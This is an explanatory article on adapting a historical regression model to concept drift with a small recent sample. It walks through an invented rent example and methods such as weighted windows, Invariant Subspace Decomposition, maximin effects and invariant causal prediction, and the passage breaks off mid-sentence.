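# Adapting a historical predictor with a small recent sample: keeping the stable part of a model and re-estimating the part that has drifted

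## Old data, new data and what can change between them

A predictive model estimates an outcome from inputs, such as the rent of a flat from its size and location or a patient's risk from a set of measurements. Analysts fit the model to past cases with known outcomes and then apply it to new ones. If the relation between inputs and outcome changes, the old model becomes wrong. Analysts then have a long record from before the change but, for a while, too few cases from after it to fit a new model. Statisticians, econometricians and machine-learning researchers have all worked on this problem. Because a change can leave part of a model intact, one family of methods keeps that part from the old data and uses the new cases to re-estimate the rest.

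### A rent model before and after 2020

Suppose a letting agency predicts monthly rent, in dollars, from floor area in square metres and distance from the city centre in kilometres. It has 2,000 leases from before March 2020, and apart from some scatter they follow this rule (the figures here are invented):

rent = 900 + 15 × area − 40 × distance

A flat of 60 square metres costs 1,800 dollars in the centre and 1,160 dollars 16 kilometres out. Then the pandemic arrives. Gupta, Mittal and colleagues (2021), in *Flattening the Curve*, found that in most US metropolitan areas rents fell in the centre and rose further out. The rent gradient, which is the rate at which rents fall with distance, had almost reached zero by the end of 2020, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Escape from the city*. Let the rule in the agency's city become

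rent = 660 + 15 × area − 10 × distance

The central flat now costs 1,560 dollars and the outlying one 1,400. The agency does not know this rule, but it has eight leases signed since the change.

The 2,000 old leases are the historical data and the eight new ones are the adaptation data, to use the terms in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister, 2025). The number of adaptation cases is m, here 8. The number of coefficients in the old model is p, here 3 (900, 15 and −40), including the constant.

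A model of this form, a constant plus each input times a coefficient, is a linear regression. The usual way to fit one is least squares, which means choosing the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual outcomes. Some gap, called noise, always remains because rents also depend on things like new kitchens and noisy streets. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 150 dollars, so its variance, the average squared deviation, is 22,500.

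An estimate's error comes from variance and bias. If the agency drew another eight leases from the same market and fitted the model again, it would get somewhat different coefficients. The variance measures how much an estimate scatters across such draws, and the bias is the gap between its average and the true value. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. More cases of the same kind reduce the variance but not the bias, so an estimate from 2,000 leases from the wrong period is very precise but still biased.

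### Changes in the relation and changes in the inputs

The agency experienced a concept shift, meaning that the relation between inputs and outcome changed, so the same flat now fetches a different rent. If only the inputs shift, statisticians call it covariate shift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates covariate shift with a car detector trained on sunny days and now used in snow, which changes the pictures but not what counts as a car. Its example of a changed relation is a patient who develops resistance to a drug, so that the same dose now has a different effect.

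If the agency had only started to receive more large suburban flats, at the old prices, its coefficients would still be right, provided that the linear rule was true. If the rule was only an approximation, the best-fitting line can change when the inputs do. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) treats this case separately, as misspecification.

Concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, is common in tabular data such as census records. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 169 pairs of datasets in which a model fitted on one lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy on the other. Concept shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87% of the pairs. But most of the cases they single out compare places. In the comparison across time that they plot, from 2010 to 2017, accuracy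 fell by 6.4 points and concept shift explained only 13% of the fall. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how often concept shift occurs from one period to the next.

They suspect that missing variables are the cause, and one of their cases supports this. The accuracy of an income classifier fitted in California fell from 81.7% to 71.4% in Puerto Rico. After they added a variable for ability to speak English, accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 79.7%. Much of the apparent change in the relation between the inputs and income was a shift in English ability, which the original model did not include.

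Inputs alone cannot reveal a concept shift. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) makes this point about drift detectors that work without labels (known outcomes), which can detect only changes in the inputs. The agency could learn nothing about the new gradient from a list of vacant flats without their rents.

### Keeping the old model, starting again, pooling

The agency's old model now overestimates central rents by 240 dollars and underestimates rents 16 kilometres out by the same amount. With flats spread evenly between those distances, the average squared bias is 19,200, or 0.85 times the noise variance. This is the model's excess prediction error, its mean squared error beyond that of the best model for the new period, and another 10,000 old leases would not reduce it.

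The opposite approach is to fit all three coefficients to the eight new leases. This fit has no bias, but its variance is large. On average its excess prediction error is at least p/m times the noise variance, here three eighths, and with so few cases it is usually well above that minimum. As m falls towards p, the estimates become very unstable. Three leases determine three coefficients exactly, so the fitted rule reproduces all three rents, including the effects of kitchens and noisy streets. With two leases, infinitely many rules fit perfectly.

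Pooling the eight new leases with the old ones barely changes the distance coefficient. If distances vary equally in both periods, the pooled coefficient is near the average of −40 and −10, weighted by the number of leases, which is −39.9. If the agency waits until it has 2,000 new leases as well, pooling gives about −25, which is wrong for both periods.

### Recent windows and weights that fall with age

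Most practical methods sit between these extremes and let old cases count for less. Weighted least squares minimises

$$\sum_t w_t\,(y_t - x_t^\top \beta)^2,$$

where $y_t$ is the outcome of case t, $x_t$ its inputs, $\beta$ the vector of coefficients and $w_t$ the weight of the case. A rolling window gives equal weight to the latest s cases and none to earlier ones. Exponential forgetting multiplies the weight by a factor λ below 1 for each step back in time. *QueryMarket* (2026), which uses this scheme for least squares on streaming data, puts the effective memory at 1/(1−λ), or 100 steps for λ = 0.99.

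In the rent example, with one lease per step, λ = 0.99 gives the eight new leases 8% of the total weight, and the distance coefficient comes out near −38. Lowering λ to 0.75 gives them 90% of the weight and brings the coefficient to about −13. However, the agency is then fitting three coefficients to an effective sample of only seven leases, by the usual measure of one divided by the sum of the squared weights (for weights that add up to one). The floor-area coefficient never changed and had been estimated precisely from 2,000 leases, but it is now as uncertain as the others.

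Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, make this trade-off precise. They split the excess error of a weighted fit into a learning error, which shrinks as the effective sample grows, and a drift error, which comes from including cases that follow another rule. For a single abrupt change followed by m new cases, and a window of the latest s cases with s at least m, their bound for linear regression has the form

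$$\frac{c}{s} + A\left(1-\frac{m}{s}\right)^2.$$

Here c is p times the logarithm of the sample size, A grows with the square of the size of the change, and the bracket is the share of old cases in the window. Provided that c is smaller than 2Am, the best window length brings the bound down to

$$\frac{c}{m}\left(1-\frac{c}{4Am}\right).$$

The first factor is the bound for the m new cases alone. The bracket is everything a perfectly chosen window adds, and it is close to 1 after a large change. These are upper bounds that ignore constants, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size. Still, for any choice of s, c counts all p coefficients, including those that have not changed.

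In practice nobody knows A, and much recent work chooses the window or the weights from data. Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, pool recent data with older data unless a test detects that this does harm. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, add that the right window depends on the model, because a complex model needs a longer window, which includes more outdated conditions. Choosing the model and window together raised out-of-sample R² (the share of variation that the predictions explain) by 14% on US industry portfolios, relative to fixed-window and regime-switching benchmarks.

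In *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025) derive the weights from a model of the drift. They assume that each period's distribution differs from a common parent through many small random disturbances, and they choose the weights that minimise the sum of a drift term and a sampling-noise term. Pooling is optimal when sampling noise dominates. When drift dominates, the best weights depend on how the disturbances persist. Under one standard time-series model, only the latest period gets extra weight, while under another the extra weight falls exponentially for older periods. In both cases, every period also gets a small equal weight.

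On 15 stock indices, the estimated weights predicted next-day volatility better than pooling all the data or using only the last ten weeks, and about as well as ordinary exponential weighting. Another experiment reweighted the last layer of image classifiers trained on yearbook portraits from before 1970 and tested them on later portraits. Accuracy rose for ten of eleven training methods, including from 80.9% to 84.0% for plain supervised learning.

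Weighting stops being the right tool when their assumption fails. In their model, the disturbances inflate the error of every average computed from the data by the same factor. No feature of the distribution is more stable than any other, so a single weight per period is enough. The rent example breaks this assumption, since the price of a kilometre changed while the price of a square metre did not.

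Weighting data by age does not always help, even when no other method is available. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (Baranovski, 2026) examines how to choose between models by their accuracy on successive past periods. In US earnings data, education replaced sex as the best single predictor of pay in 1983 and remained the best. With 2,000 workers a year, selection based on the latest year alone switched to education first, followed by weights that halve every five years in 1988 and equal weights in 1990. With 100 workers a year or fewer, the latest year alone did three to four times worse than the halving weights. In flight-delay data, the best predictor changed for a month or two and then changed back, and equal weights did best with 250 or more flights a month.

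Keeping old data can also work better than discarding it. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) compares its method, which keeps old data and sorts them into new bins, with a policy that drops everything before each detected change. That policy is a deliberately strong baseline, with a window that starts at the estimated change and grows as data arrive, but the method that keeps old data still did better.

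### Spending the new cases only where something has moved

A weight applies to a whole lease, so every coefficient gets the same memory. The alternative is to give different parts of the model different memories. The agency's two rules are both instances of

rent = 580 + 15 × area + b × (distance − 8)

with b = −40 before the change and b = −10 after it. Written in the original form, two of the three coefficients changed. But they changed together, in such a way that rents eight kilometres out stayed where they were, and only one number is really new. To estimate it, the agency subtracts 580 + 15 × area from each of the eight new rents and regresses what is left on distance minus 8. The floor on the excess error drops from three eighths of the noise variance to one eighth, apart from a very small error in the numbers carried over from 2,000 leases. Here 580 and 15 form the stable component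 of the model and b the drifting component. In general either component can consist of single coefficients or of combinations of them.

Econometricians have long used the simplest version, called partial structural change, in which some named coefficients may change and the others stay fixed. The survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) notes that this can give more precise estimates and more powerful tests than letting every coefficient change. In real data, some coefficients do change more than others. *Changes in Risk Appreciation, and Short Memory of House Buyers* (2023) studied house sales in Christchurch, New Zealand, before and after lockdown, and found that the price buyers put on land area changed more than the price they put on floor area.

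### Why something has to be assumed

The subtraction worked because the agency knew that rents would pivot at eight kilometres and that the price of floor area would stay the same. It cannot learn either of these things from the 2,000 leases if they all follow one rule. If rents had tilted around the same point several times in the past, the agency could have seen the pattern, but it would still have had to assume that the next change would be of the same kind. Brock and Nagler call prediction in this setting "hopeless without further assumptions", because the next distribution can be completely unrelated to the earlier ones.

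Each method above rests on such an assumption. Someone who keeps the old model assumes that at most the inputs have shifted. Someone who weights data by age assumes that recent periods resemble the next one more than distant periods do, which was false for the flight delays. Lazzaretto and colleagues assume that the directions in which the coefficients stayed constant throughout the historical data will stay constant in future. This is weaker than assuming a constant model, and it lets the coefficients vary arbitrarily in the other directions within the historical data. It also permits zero-shot prediction, which uses the stable component alone to predict before any labelled case from the new period exists.

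The assumption is needed because the adaptation data are scarce, so those data can test it only weakly. If heating costs rose and tenants began to pay less for each extra square metre, an agency that held the coefficient at 15 would overprice large flats, and eight leases might not show the error. In a related check, Kim, Qu and Perron (2026), in *sysbreak*, used simulated data with two known changes and held the model's constants fixed across periods, although the true constants had changed. The estimated dates of the changes were still correct, but the coefficient estimates were distorted.

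## Dividing a linear model into a stable and a drifting part

The letting agency had only one new number to estimate, because rents had tilted around a fixed point. Invariant Subspace Decomposition, the method of Lazzaretto and colleagues, searches for patterns of this kind in models with too many inputs to spot them by eye. The method is easiest to understand if we first assume that the analyst knows the true distribution of the data in every past period. With a finite record, the analyst also has to estimate how the model divides into stable and drifting parts.

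The model for the outcome $Y_t$ and the inputs $X_t$ is

$$Y_t = X_t^\top \gamma_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the vector of coefficients at time t and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise that averages zero whatever the inputs are. The coefficients can change over time, and so can $\Sigma_t$, the covariance matrix of the inputs, which contains their variances and the covariances between them. The constant is missing because the theory works with variances and covariances, which a constant does not affect. The analyst can estimate it separately.

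The central result is that, under two assumptions,

$$\gamma_t = \beta_{\text{inv}} + \delta_t.$$

The stable component $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ does not change over time and lies in a fixed subspace $S_{\text{inv}}$ of the space of coefficient vectors. A subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. The drifting component $\delta_t$ lies in the orthogonal complement $S_{\text{res}}$, which contains every direction at right angles to $S_{\text{inv}}$. If $S_{\text{res}}$ is a line, a single number describes the drift, however many coefficients it affects.

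Any vector can be split into perpendicular pieces, but this split is useful because each piece solves its own regression problem, and only the regression for $\delta_t$ needs data from the new period.

### Why the problem splits in two

Lazzaretto and colleagues judge a coefficient vector $\beta$ by its explained variance,

$$\Delta_t(\beta) = \text{Var}(Y_t) - \text{Var}(Y_t - X_t^\top\beta).$$

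This is how much the error variance falls when the analyst predicts with $\beta$ instead of the best constant. It is largest at $\beta = \gamma_t$. A negative value means that $\beta$ predicts worse than the constant, so the agency would do better to quote the average rent for every flat.

Expanding the variance of the difference gives

$$\Delta_t(\beta) = 2\,\text{Cov}(Y_t, X_t^\top\beta) - \text{Var}(X_t^\top\beta).$$

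Now write $\beta$ as b + d, with b in $S_{\text{inv}}$ and d in $S_{\text{res}}$. The covariance term is the sum of a term for b and a term for d. The variance term also splits if $X_t^\top b$ and $X_t^\top d$ are uncorrelated, since the variance of a sum of uncorrelated quantities is the sum of their variances. So if the projections of the inputs onto the two subspaces are uncorrelated at all times,

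$$\Delta_t(b+d) = \Delta_t(b) + \Delta_t(d),$$

and the analyst can choose b and d separately. In the search for b, the drifting part of the outcome behaves like additional noise, because it is uncorrelated with everything b can predict. The best b is therefore $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ in every period, and the analyst can pool all n historical observations to find it:

$$\gamma_t = \underset{\beta \in S_{\text{inv}}}{\arg\max}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \Delta_s(\beta) \;+\; \underset{\beta \in S_{\text{res}}}{\arg\max}\; \Delta_t(\beta).$$

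The analyst estimates the first term, $\beta_{\text{inv}}$, by ordinary least squares, regressing the outcome on the inputs projected onto $S_{\text{inv}}$ over the whole history. To estimate the second, the analyst subtracts the predictions of $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ from the outcomes of period t and regresses the residuals on the inputs projected onto $S_{\text{res}}$. This second regression has only as many unknowns as $S_{\text{res}}$ has dimensions.

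### What goes wrong when the projections are correlated

Suppose larger flats tend to lie further out, by 0.1 kilometres for each extra square metre. If the agency regresses rent on floor area alone, the area coefficient absorbs part of the effect of distance. The coefficient is 15 − 40 × 0.1 = 11 before the change and 15 − 10 × 0.1 = 14 after it, although the true price of a square metre is 15 throughout. Pooling the two periods gives a coefficient between 11 and 14, which is wrong for both periods.

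This is omitted-variable bias. In general, a regression on the stable directions alone returns

$$\beta_{\text{inv}} + \Sigma_{ss}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{sd}\,\delta_t,$$

where $\Sigma_{ss}$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs along the stable directions and $\Sigma_{sd}$ their covariance with the inputs along the drifting ones. The bias moves with $\delta_t$, so a truly stable component looks as if it were drifting. It vanishes when $\Sigma_{sd}$ is zero. Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2026), in *Invariance-based dynamic regret minimization*, apply the same division to sequential decisions and rely on this condition to rule out the bias in both components.

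The method can still work with correlated inputs if the analyst can choose other axes. Suppose that in both periods flats are on average 1.6 square metres larger for each kilometre from the centre. The agency can then replace floor area with excess area, area − 1.6 × distance, which is uncorrelated with distance. Apart from the constant, the old rule becomes 15 × excess area − 16 × distance, and the new one becomes 15 × excess area + 14 × distance. A regression on excess area alone gives a coefficient of 15 in both periods.

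The two axes in this solution are not at right angles. Lazzaretto and colleagues extend their theory to such oblique divisions. The stable part is then at least as large as in the best right-angled division, and can be larger. The same regression formulas work, although the two components no longer separately maximise explained variance over their subspaces.

### An example in which both coefficients move

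The running example of Lazzaretto and colleagues has only two inputs, so a reader can follow the whole construction by hand. The coefficients move in a straight line from about (3.60, 0.23) at the start of the history to (1.87, 1.23) at the end. Someone who examined the coefficients one at a time would conclude that the whole model had changed.

Turning the axes clockwise by 30 degrees gives new axes along (0.866, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.866). The coordinate of the coefficient vector along each axis is the vector's inner product with that direction. Along (0.5, 0.866), the coordinate starts at 0.5 × 3.60 + 0.866 × 0.23 = 2 and ends at 0.5 × 1.87 + 0.866 × 1.23 = 2.

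| | Start of history | End of history |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of input 1 | 3.60 | 1.87 |
| Coefficient of input 2 | 0.23 | 1.23 |
| Coordinate along (0.866, −0.5) | 3 | 1 |
| Coordinate along (0.5, 0.866) | 2 | 2 |

The stable component is (1, 1.73), which is twice the unit vector (0.5, 0.866). The drifting component shrinks along the same line from (2.60, −1.50) to (0.87, −0.50). Adding the stable and drifting components gives the original coefficients.

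The inputs also meet the condition on correlations, because their covariance along the turned axes is always zero. Their variances along those axes are random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn anew at each time, so the correlation between the original inputs changes. It is 0.54 when the variances are 0.2 and 0.8, and −0.54 when they are 0.8 and 0.2.

After the historical data ends, the stable coordinate stays at 2, while the drifting coordinate, which had never been below 1, takes values between 1 and −1.5. Even so, an analyst who knows the two directions has to re-estimate only one number.

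### Uniqueness of the division

To construct $S_{\text{inv}}$, Lazzaretto and colleagues first divide the space into as many mutually perpendicular subspaces as they can while keeping the projections of the inputs onto different subspaces uncorrelated throughout the history. They then assign each subspace to $S_{\text{inv}}$ if the best coefficients within it were the same at all historical times, and to $S_{\text{res}}$ otherwise. The division has to be as fine as possible because a subspace that contains both a stable and a drifting direction is assigned entirely to $S_{\text{res}}$, including the stable direction.

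Sometimes several divisions are equally fine. The first assumption is that they all lead to the same $S_{\text{inv}}$. Lazzaretto and colleagues give a case with three inputs in which this fails. The inputs are always uncorrelated, and their variances are either (2, 2, 1) or (3, 3, 2). The coefficients are (1, t, 1), so only the second one changes. If the analyst divides the space along the original axes, the first and third directions are stable and

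$$\beta_{\text{inv}} = (1, 0, 1).$$

But the first two inputs always have equal variances, and two uncorrelated inputs with equal variances stay uncorrelated if the analyst rotates their axes by any angle. A rotation by 45 degrees therefore gives another division into three lines, just as fine as the first. The coordinates of the coefficients along the two rotated axes are $(1-t)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1+t)/\sqrt{2}$. Both now change with t, so only the third direction is stable and

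$$\beta_{\text{inv}} = (0, 0, 1).$$

Both answers are valid, because the two components add up to the true coefficients and the stable component is constant. But the second division leaves two numbers to re-estimate instead of one. It also makes prediction without new data less accurate. When the variances are (2, 2, 1), its stable component explains a variance of 1 instead of 3. The definition in the 2026 paper excludes the second division by requiring the stable subspace to have the largest possible dimension.

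The assumption is mild in practice. It holds if the covariance matrix of the inputs has distinct eigenvalues at even one historical time. The eigenvalues are the variances of the inputs along the matrix's principal axes, and when they are all different, those axes are unique. In the two-input example, the variances along the turned axes only need to differ at one historical time.

### Persistence into the future

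The second assumption is that the division persists. At all future times, the best coefficients within $S_{\text{inv}}$ must stay the same, and the projections of the inputs onto $S_{\text{inv}}$ and $S_{\text{res}}$ must remain uncorrelated. The finer divisions inside each subspace may stop holding, and $\delta_t$ may take any value in $S_{\text{res}}$.

In the two-input example, suppose the coordinate assumed to be stable falls from 2 to e in the new period while the analyst continues to use 2. With a variance of 0.5 along that axis, the explained variance of $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ is 2e − 2. It reaches zero at e = 1, half the old value, and below that the stable component makes predictions worse. Treating a stable direction as drifting is a less serious mistake. Lazzaretto and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that it gives up some of the benefit but is not incorrect, whereas treating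 a drifting direction as stable causes a loss that grows with the distance between the new coefficient and its historical average.

A change in the inputs alone can violate the condition on the inputs. Suppose both projections have variance 0.5, the stable coordinate stays at 2, and the drifting coordinate is −1.5. If the projections remain uncorrelated, $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ explains a variance of 2. If their correlation rises to 0.8, the explained variance falls to 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, although the stable coordinate has not changed. This is a problem when the analyst predicts with $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ alone. With labelled data from the new period and an accurate $\beta_{\text{inv}}$, the analyst can subtract the stable part from the response and regress the remainder on the drifting direction, and the correlation does not bias that regression.

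### Predicting before any new outcome is known

In zero-shot prediction, the analyst knows $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ and nothing about $\delta_t$. Lazzaretto and colleagues prove that predicting with $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ alone is then worst-case optimal, provided that $\delta_t$ can take any value in $S_{\text{res}}$:

$$\beta_{\text{inv}} = \underset{\beta}{\arg\max}\; \inf_{\delta_t \in S_{\text{res}}} \Delta_t(\beta).$$

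The proof is short, and the two-input example contains all of it. Suppose the analyst uses the correct value 2 along the stable axis and some value c along the drifting axis, where the true value is d. With variances $\sigma_1$ along the drifting axis and $\sigma_2$ along the stable one, the explained variance is

$$4\sigma_2 + \sigma_1(2cd - c^2).$$

If c is nonzero, a d of the opposite sign and large enough magnitude makes this as low as one likes. Only c = 0 removes the dependence on d. This leaves the vectors in $S_{\text{inv}}$, of which $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ is the best by definition.

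The guarantee compares $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ with a constant prediction and does not bound the size of its errors. With unlimited drift, every fixed predictor has unbounded expected squared error, including $\beta_{\text{inv}}$, which ignores the drifting part. Whatever the drift, $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ always explains an amount of variance equal to the variance of its own predictions. This gain is small if the stable directions matter little for the outcome.

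Assuming unlimited drift is also pessimistic. Under this assumption, if area and distance are uncorrelated, the letting agency would price flats by floor area alone, as if a suburban location were as likely to raise the rent as to lower it. But an agency that has seen distance coefficients of −40 and −10 has reason to expect another negative one.

### The maximin effect

A less pessimistic answer is to guard only against the kinds of relation that have already occurred. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, define the maximin effect as the coefficient vector with the highest explained variance in its worst past period:

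$$\beta_{\text{maximin}} = \underset{\beta}{\arg\max}\; \min_{t \le n} \Delta_t(\beta).$$

They assume that the inputs have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ throughout, and show that the maximin effect is the point closest to the origin in the convex hull of all past coefficient vectors, the smallest convex set that contains them. For two vectors, the hull is the line segment between them. The squared distance of a vector $\beta$ from the origin is $\beta^\top\Sigma\beta$, the variance of its predictions. If the hull contains the origin, the maximin effect is zero and the safest prediction is a constant. For the agency, the hull runs from (15, −40) to (15, −10), and with uncorrelated inputs the closest point is (15, −10), so the agency would keep the weaker of the two distance effects.

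In one of their examples, two independent inputs have variance 1 and coefficients (1, η), where η varies evenly between −4 and 6. Pooled least squares gives (1, 1), and its explained variance is 2η, which is negative for two fifths of the range. The maximin effect is (1, 0), which explains half as much on average but has an explained variance of 1 for every value of η.

Here too, the worst case is the smallest gain over a constant prediction. An analyst who wanted to minimise the largest squared error would instead choose (1, 1), whose worst error beyond noise is 25, compared with 36 for (1, 0). Meinshausen and Bühlmann rejected that criterion because a few unusual past coefficients can change its solution drastically. Adding past coefficients can only move the maximin effect closer to the origin or leave it unchanged.

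They also tried the estimator on ten years of minute-by-minute prices of twelve financial futures. The task was to predict the next minute's return on the euro–dollar exchange rate from the previous five minutes of all twelve series, which makes 60 inputs. Least squares, fitted to more than half a million observations, did well at the start of the training period, but its performance then declined and was much worse on the later test data. The maximin estimate, computed from three consecutive blocks of equal length, predicted about as well on the test data as on the training data. They concede that the choice of three blocks was rather arbitrary.

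The maximin effect and $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ differ in how much they rely on past variation. In the example with the turned axes, past coefficients run from (3, 2) to (1, 2), with the drifting coordinate first. If both variances are 0.5, the maximin effect is (1, 2), the pooled fit is (2, 2) and $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ is (0, 2). The table gives the variance each explains for several values of the drifting coordinate. The first two values lie within the historical range, and −1.5 is the lowest value reached after the historical period.

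| Drifting coordinate | Correct coefficients | Pooled fit | Maximin effect | $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| −1.5 | 3.1 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| −3 | 6.5 | −6 | −1.5 | 2 |

Within the historical range, $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ never explains more than the maximin effect, and Lazzaretto and colleagues note that this holds generally. Once the drifting coordinate falls below 0.5, $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ explains more. If that coordinate had taken both signs in the past, the hull would have included (0, 2) and the two methods would have given the same result.

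The same contrast appears in the covariance between a predictor's output and its remaining error. For the maximin effect, this covariance is nonnegative in every past period, so its predictions may understate the signal but are never negatively correlated with it. For $\beta_{\text{inv}}$, the covariance is zero. This stricter condition means that the variance explained by $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ does not depend on $\gamma_t$ and, given persistence, extends the guarantee to coefficients outside the past range.

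A practical advantage of the maximin effect is that it requires no division into subspaces, which would be ambiguous in the example of Meinshausen and Bühlmann because the input variances are equal. But it mixes the stable and drifting parts in a single vector, so, unlike the division, it does not identify which directions to re-estimate when new labels arrive.

### Stable subsets of inputs

An older approach looks for stability in subsets of the inputs. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) presents invariant causal prediction, which uses data from several environments, such as different experiments or periods. The method assumes that some subset of the inputs predicts the outcome in the same way in every environment. The coefficients on that subset and the distribution of the noise must stay the same, and the noise must be independent of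 the inputs in the subset. The inputs may change arbitrarily between environments.

For every subset of inputs, the procedure tests whether the regression coefficients and the residual variance are equal across environments, and it rejects the subset if they are not. It returns the inputs that belong to all the surviving subsets. If each test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most 5%, then with probability at least 95% the true stable subset survives and therefore contains every returned input.

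This kind of stability has a causal interpretation. The direct causes of the outcome form a stable subset if the environments differ through interventions on the inputs but not on the outcome itself, and if no hidden variable interferes. Peters and colleagues illustrate this with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied clearly more in the experiments with knockouts than in the data without them, but the distribution of that gene's activity given the activity of a second gene did not differ significantly between the two.

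This method rules out interventions on the outcome's own mechanism, but the letting agency faced one when the effect of distance on rent changed. Area and distance together therefore fail the test. Area alone also fails, even if it is uncorrelated with distance and its coefficient is 15 in both periods, because the omitted distance effect goes into the residual. If flats lie evenly between 0 and 16 kilometres out, the residual's standard deviation falls from 238 to 157 dollars. The subspace method allows this change because it requires a stable coefficient but not a stable residual.

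In the example with the turned axes, no subset of the inputs has stable coefficients. With variances of 0.2 along the drifting axis and 0.8 along the stable one, a regression on the first input alone gives a coefficient of 3.77 at the start of the history and 2.78 at the end. A regression on the second input alone gives 1.67 and 1.98. The stable quantity is a combination of both inputs, so selecting inputs cannot isolate it.

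The right-angled division can also fail to find any stable part when a stable subset of inputs exists. Suppose input 1 causes the outcome, with coefficient 1 and noise of variance 1, and input 2 is a measurement of the outcome by an imperfect instrument. Between two periods, the variance of input 1 rises from 1 to 4 and the variance of the instrument's error rises from 1 to 3. A regression on both inputs gives coefficients of (0.5, 0.5) in the first period and (0.75, 0.25) in the second, because the instrument has become less reliable. Invariant causal prediction identifies input 1, the only subset with a constant coefficient and constant noise. No pair of perpendicular directions has uncorrelated projections in both periods, so the right-angled division treats the whole plane as drifting.

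An oblique division recovers the causal answer. Input 1 is uncorrelated with the difference between input 2 and input 1, which consists only of the outcome's noise and the instrument's error. In these terms the best prediction is

input 1 + w × (input 2 − input 1),

with w = 0.5 in the first period and 0.25 in the second. The stable component is the effect of the cause, and the drifting component is the weight on the instrument.

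## Learning the division from historical data

To divide a model into stable and drifting parts, the analyst needs the input covariances and the coefficients for every past period. Real records usually have only one observation per period, such as a single lease, which is too little to estimate either. Lazzaretto and colleagues therefore estimate both from longer stretches of history. They then look for directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated in every stretch, and check which of these directions have kept the same coefficient.

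### Cutting the history into windows

The analyst divides the n historical observations into K windows and, for each window k, computes the sample covariance matrix of the inputs, $\hat\Sigma_k$, and the least-squares coefficients, $\hat\gamma_k$. In their simulations, Lazzaretto and colleagues used 25 overlapping windows, each covering an eighth of the history.

Long windows blur changes in the covariances, but short windows give noisy estimates. The sample correlation between two uncorrelated inputs in a window of $w$ observations varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{w}$. This is 0.04 for a window of 750 observations from a history of 6,000, and 0.13 for a window of 62 from a history of 500.

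Only the covariances have to stay roughly constant within a window. The drifting coefficients can jump at every observation, because the regression then estimates something close to their average. The stable component of that average is the same in every window. In a simulation, Lazzaretto and colleagues redrew the drifting coefficients at each time point and could still recover the stable component.

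### One rotation for all the windows

Suppose three inputs have these covariance matrices in two windows:

$$\Sigma_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&1\\2&3&-1\\1&-1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1\\-1&2&1\\-1&1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every pair of inputs is correlated in both windows. Now keep the third axis and turn the first two by 45 degrees, so that they point along (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). In the new axes the matrices become

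$$\begin{pmatrix}5&0&0\\0&1&1.41\\0&1.41&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&3&-1.41\\0&-1.41&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices are now block diagonal, with one block of size one, one of size two, and zeros elsewhere. The larger block cannot be split because the rotation that would remove its correlation in the first window differs from the one that would remove it in the second. Joint block diagonalization means finding a single rotation that gives all the matrices the same block structure, with as many blocks as possible.

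Suppose the regression coefficients are (3, 1, 2) in the first window and (1, 3, 0) in the second. All three have changed, but the coordinate along the first new axis is $(3+1)/\sqrt2 = 2.83$ in the first window and $(1+3)/\sqrt2 = 2.83$ in the second. The small block is therefore stable, and $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ is (2, 2, 0). The coordinates in the larger block have changed, so the analyst has to re-estimate two numbers instead of three.

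With estimated matrices, the zeros are never exact. A rotation of p axes has p(p−1)/2 free angles, and each covariance matrix has just as many off-diagonal entries, so in general a rotation can diagonalize only one matrix. Oblique axes can diagonalize two. For more than two, an approximate solution is usually the only option, according to *Stationary subspace analysis for spatial data* (2026). Cai and Li add in *Perturbation Analysis for Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization* (2017) that even if the true matrices have an exact solution, an arbitrarily small disturbance can destroy it.

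Lazzaretto and colleagues use an existing algorithm, uwedge, to find the axes that make the off-diagonal entries as small as possible across the windows. For each pair of axes, they then take the largest absolute covariance in any window and treat it as zero if it is below a cutoff. Axes that remain linked go into the same block. They choose the cutoff that minimises the average size of the entries outside the blocks, plus a penalty proportional to the share of the matrix that the blocks occupy (five ninths in the example). Without the penalty, a single block containing every axis would always give the minimum, since it leaves no entries outside.

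*Stationary subspace analysis for spatial data* warns that a matrix with much larger entries than the others can dominate the result, and that rescaling the matrices can amplify noise. A window in which the inputs varied unusually widely could therefore have too much influence on the axes.

### Testing each block for constancy

The analyst next averages the window coefficients $\hat\gamma_k$, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and projects the average onto each block. Let $\bar\gamma_j$ be its part in block j. If the true coefficients in the block never changed, predictions from $\bar\gamma_j$ should be uncorrelated with the remaining error in every window. The analyst therefore computes

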